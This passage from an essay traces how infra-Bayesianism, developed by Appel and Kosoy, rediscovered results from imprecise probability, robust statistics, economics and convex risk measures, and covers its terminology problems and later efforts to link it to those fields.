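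The month Appel spent on payoffs in [0, 1] is less clearly a loss. Föllmer and Schied's positions can take any bounded values, so someone who began with their theorem would have had from the start the generality that Appel eventually reached. But Appel and Kosoy had reasons for the restriction. Their utility functions had a best and a worst value, and the normalisation h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1 assigns 0 to the worst payoff function and 1 to the best.

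They also replaced a notion of distance between beliefs, to which they had devoted ten propositions. It takes the difference |h(f) − h′(f)|, divides it by the largest of 1, the Lipschitz constant of f and the largest absolute value of f, and then takes the supremum over f. For ordinary distributions, convergence in this distance is the same as convergence of every expected value. For infradistributions it isn't, as an example with two outcomes at distance 1 shows. Let

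hₙ(f) = min(f₁, f₂ + n) and h(f) = f₁.

For any fixed f, hₙ(f) and h(f) agree once n is large enough. But at f = (t, 0) with t > n, they differ by t − n. Dividing by t gives a ratio that approaches 1 as t grows, so the distance between hₙ and h is 1 for every n. Appel later derived two other topologies from continuity requirements and wrote that the old propositions were correct but not about the right thing.

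Since the 1960s, convex analysts had studied the related question of which kinds of convergence are preserved by conjugation. Robert Wijsman answered it for finite-dimensional spaces, and Umberto Mosco answered it for reflexive Banach spaces in 1971. The bounded continuous functions on an infinite space don't form a reflexive space, so Appel could have used these theorems as a guide but would still have had to search.

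Familiar techniques might have saved work in later results too. Suppose an agent values an expected utility of x in environment e at V(e, x), where V increases with x, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case V. Appel proved that some infra-Bayesian belief ranks all policies in the same way, provided that the slope of V in x stays above some a > 0 and its second derivative stays below some B. He reported that nearly all of the difficulty lay in finding a single increasing function g that makes g(V) concave in x for every environment. Up to a positive factor, g(y) = 1 − e^(−ky) is enough for any positive k ≥ B/a², because the second derivative of g(V) is

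k·e^(−kV)·(V″ − k(V′)²),

which is then never positive. Economists call this step concavification, and Bruno de Finetti studied the general problem in 1949.

In the same post, Appel introduced "infrafunctions", which reverse the roles of measures and payoff functions. An infrafunction assigns to a distribution μ the lowest value of μ(f) + b over a set of pairs (f, b). Appel noted that such functionals seem to capture every case in which randomising beats a deterministic choice, and he called their theory wide open. In *Maxmin under risk* (2002), Fabio Maccheroni had already given axioms for the main case, in which a person ranks lotteries by their lowest expected utility over a set of utility functions. The constants b make no difference, since μ(f) + b is the expected value of f + b.

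### Names and readers

The private vocabulary also made such connections hard for readers to find. One commenter searched for videos on "inframeasure theory", found none, and concluded that the posts explained original research from scratch for almost the first time. A search for "lower previsions" would have led to a textbook from 1991. Another reader described infradistributions as sets of distributions with a good update rule, which the reader said imprecise probability lacked. Kosoy, one of the theory's founders, corrected this by pointing to Gilboa and Schmeidler.

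Even the inventors of infra-Bayesianism had not settled its vocabulary. Appel preferred to order beliefs by information, with smaller sets higher up, as domain theorists do, while Kosoy preferred to put larger sets higher up, as is usual in lattice theory. "Supremum" therefore means an intersection in Appel's convention and a union in Kosoy's. In a later post, Appel gives four names for what the post treats as a single kind of object, including "causal law" and "infraenvironment", and acknowledges that the terminology needs sorting out.

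According to an edit now at the top of Diffractor's introduction, the sequence should not be used as an introduction, because its notation is obsolete and it was not written for teaching, though it still contains some results that appear nowhere else. One commenter calls it their favourite work of 2020 on the foundations of agency, "and I say this without actually understanding it". In a critical review in February 2023, David Matolcsi repeated Kosoy's remark that only three people fully understood the sequence. A month later, someone offered a $500 prize for an explanation in the language of game theory. The introduction's list of later posts includes six expositions of the theory, published between January 2021 and August 2025.

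Some of this difficulty has little to do with isolation. An early expositor found the sequence dense and textbook-like, but blamed the complexity of the theory and praised the intuitions that Appel and Kosoy offered. Even a reader who knew Walley's work would have had to learn about Nirvana and policy-dependent environments. The avoidable difficulty comes from new vocabulary for objects that already had names. A reader who knows one of the older fields has to work out, for example, that a minimal point with λ = 1 is a distribution with its penalty.

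### What the problem contributed

Diffractor sets three requirements for a theory of worst-case planning: a dynamically consistent update, a rule that treats hypotheses as one if they always behave alike, and a way to describe environments that depend on the agent's policy. The first two already had separate solutions. Economists had formulated the update as a ranking, and convex analysis assigns one canonical set to each functional. But the search found no earlier theory that met all three requirements.

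This is partly because other fields used their theorems for different purposes. A financial regulator wants to know how much capital a position needs now. Payoffs in scenarios that can no longer occur don't affect the answer, so there is no reason for a conditional risk measure to store them. If successive risk assessments conflict, the regulator can adopt a time-consistent measure. An infra-Bayesian agent has less freedom, because its sets of distributions come from hypotheses about the world and may not be rectangular.

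The penalties entered these fields for different reasons. Pelessoni and Vicig connect convex risk measures with liquidity risk, which arises when a large position is harder to sell than a small one. Appel and Kosoy needed the same kind of penalty to update after a coin toss. Their updates break cash additivity, so they had no reason to require it. The resulting framework uses the same objects for updating, problems involving predictors, and learning, though the learning theorems depend little on this extra generality.

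These gains are harder to credit to the separation itself. The questions came from AI alignment, and Appel and Kosoy could have asked them while consulting Walley's book. Ignorance of the literature may have kept them from treating cash additivity as fixed, but Ruszczyński and Shapiro made it optional while writing within mathematical finance. Pelessoni and Vicig also knew the financial theorem and still generalised it from vector spaces to arbitrary sets of random variables.

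### Rediscovery among the established fields

Researchers in the older fields also proved more than once that a functional with the properties of a crisp belief is the lowest expectation over a credal set. Four theories that began with different questions use this theorem, in versions that differ only in signs and the kind of space.

| Work | Field | What the functional measures |
|---|---|---|
| Huber, *Robust Statistics* (1981) | statistics | expectations when the data may not follow the assumed model exactly |
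| Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) | economics | how a person ranks uncertain acts |
| Walley (1991) | imprecise probability | the highest price a person will pay for a gamble |
| Artzner and colleagues (1999) | finance | the capital a position needs, with the sign reversed |

Artzner and colleagues had already proved their version independently when a referee pointed out that it was in Peter Huber's book. They acknowledged this in the published paper and translated Huber's terms into those of risk measurement. The general idea is older than any of these theorems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes imprecise probability models as having a long history and includes a historical appendix on earlier thinkers who seem sympathetic to them.

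Several authors in finance also found the version with penalties independently, but others learned of it sooner. A year after Föllmer and Schied's paper, Pelessoni and Vicig cited the financial work and noted that risk theorists had proved a result similar to their own envelope theorem. Pelessoni and Vicig's proof is simpler. They concluded that imprecise probability and risk measurement could benefit from each other's results. Their paper illustrates this by borrowing the idea of a penalty from finance and offering finance a way to extend or correct risk assessments made for only a few positions.

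Even so, they chose a confusing name, which shows that university researchers use private vocabulary too. A footnote in their paper explains that "convex" in "convex prevision" refers to the weights on the bets, which must add up to 1. The lower previsions themselves are concave functions.

Like the established authors, Appel and Kosoy therefore rediscovered a theorem, but the cases differ in how long the overlap went unnoticed. Appel and Kosoy recognised the connection with credal sets within months. At the end of 2020 their account still lacked the connection with convex previsions, and the search found no later infra-Bayesian text that makes it. A journal referee from finance or imprecise probability might have pointed it out. Forum readers came mostly from AI alignment, and those quoted above knew the older literature less well than Appel and Kosoy did.

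This explanation can't be tested on one case. No second team worked on the same problem with full knowledge of the literature, so nobody can say how many of the five months that knowledge would have saved, or whether it would have led to a narrower theory. Infra-Bayesianism also stood out because it had two main developers, it appeared on forums, and its developers attempted an unusually broad theory. The evidence of lost time comes mainly from Appel's recollections. There is also a selection effect, since infra-Bayesianism is visible because it survived and led to papers. Isolated projects that only reproved known theorems, or that people dropped after a literature search, leave few traces for comparison.

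### Moves toward a common language

In her second AXRP interview, in 2022, Kosoy introduced the theory as an application of imprecise probability to reinforcement learning. She said imprecise probability had been used mostly by decision theorists and economists. She and Appel had found the ideas in the opposite order, but her introduction helps newcomers find the earlier work. The nLab encyclopedia entry *infra-Bayesianism*, last revised in May 2023, also files the theory under imprecise probability and describes infradistributions as a generalisation of credal sets.

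The replacement that the 2020 introduction now recommends, Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, goes further in this direction. It begins with motivation and a thought experiment about exploiting Bayesian agents through bets. It then explains standard reinforcement learning concepts, including policies, regret and learnability, before generalising them. It introduces credal sets as classical objects of imprecise probability and explains that they are a special case of infradistributions.

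Gelb's *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* reworks a proposition from the original sequence in more detail. It also shows that if a sequence of policies converges, the credal sets of histories produced by those policies converge too. The argument uses the fact that two policies that agree up to a late time T lead to histories that differ only after T, and such histories are close under a discounted distance. The proof uses the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric and the Hausdorff topology, both standard, and needs no a-measures.

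The official titles of two recent works omit the term "infra-Bayesian", which the forum posts about them used. Kosoy's 2024 thesis is called *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, but the forum post about it was called "Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits". A paper announced on the forum in April 2025 as "Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory" is officially titled *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. A specialist in bandits or robust optimisation could find either work by its official title without having heard of infra-Bayesianism.

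Most citations between the two literatures so far are in infra-Bayesian papers. Aryal and colleagues cite Walley, Isaac Levi's 1980 work on credal probability, the founding papers on robust decision processes, and Edalat and colleagues. The search found no citation of infra-Bayesian work in the literature on risk measures or convex previsions.

Aryal and colleagues still write that infra-Bayesianism is more than an application of credal sets because an a-measure has an offset as well as a probabilistic part. But Pelessoni and Vicig's pairs already had an offset in 2003. The infra-Bayesian offset is distinctive because it is used in updating.
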